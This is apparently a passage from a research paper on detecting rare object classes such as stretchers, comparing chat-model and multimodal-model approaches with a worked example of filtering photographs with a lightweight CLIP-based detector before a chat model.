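Existing work uses these models for related tasks. *Vision Also You Need* uses a chat model to suggest possible unknown classes. For unknowns close to the known classes, the chat model receives ID images as well as class names. For more distant unknowns, the method drafts ideas in text, generates pictures of them, and gives both back to the chat model for another round. The chat model supplies candidates for the detector and isn't used to decide whether a stretcher is present.

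*LMM-Det* (2025) reports that large multimodal models did poorly at locating and identifying every object in COCO photographs, and attributes this to a lack of suitable training examples. To find a larger share of the objects, it changed the mix of training data and the way the model produces boxes. Saying whether a stretcher is present is easier than drawing boxes around everything, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. The result is still relevant because overlooking an object is the error that matters when searching for a rare class.

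A yes or no answer also gives the user no threshold to adjust. If the model misses too many stretchers, the user can reword the question, but can't choose in advance to accept 95% of ID images. If the provider makes a score available, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes", the user could set a threshold on that score.

Computation is easier to limit, because a lightweight detector can filter the photographs before a chat model processes them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 photographs show a stretcher, and GL-MCM with SAN performs as it did on VOC. It would pass about 17,000 photographs to the chat model, including 950 with a stretcher. If the chat model then accepted 95% of the photographs with a stretcher and 2% of those without (both rates are invented), the final collection would contain about 900 photographs with a stretcher and 320 without. About 74% of the collection would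 be correct, compared with less than 6% using GL-MCM with SAN alone.

Each step keeps 95% of the stretchers, so the two together would keep only 90%. The chat model's task would also be harder than usual, because the only unwanted photographs that reach it are those CLIP has already classified as stretchers.
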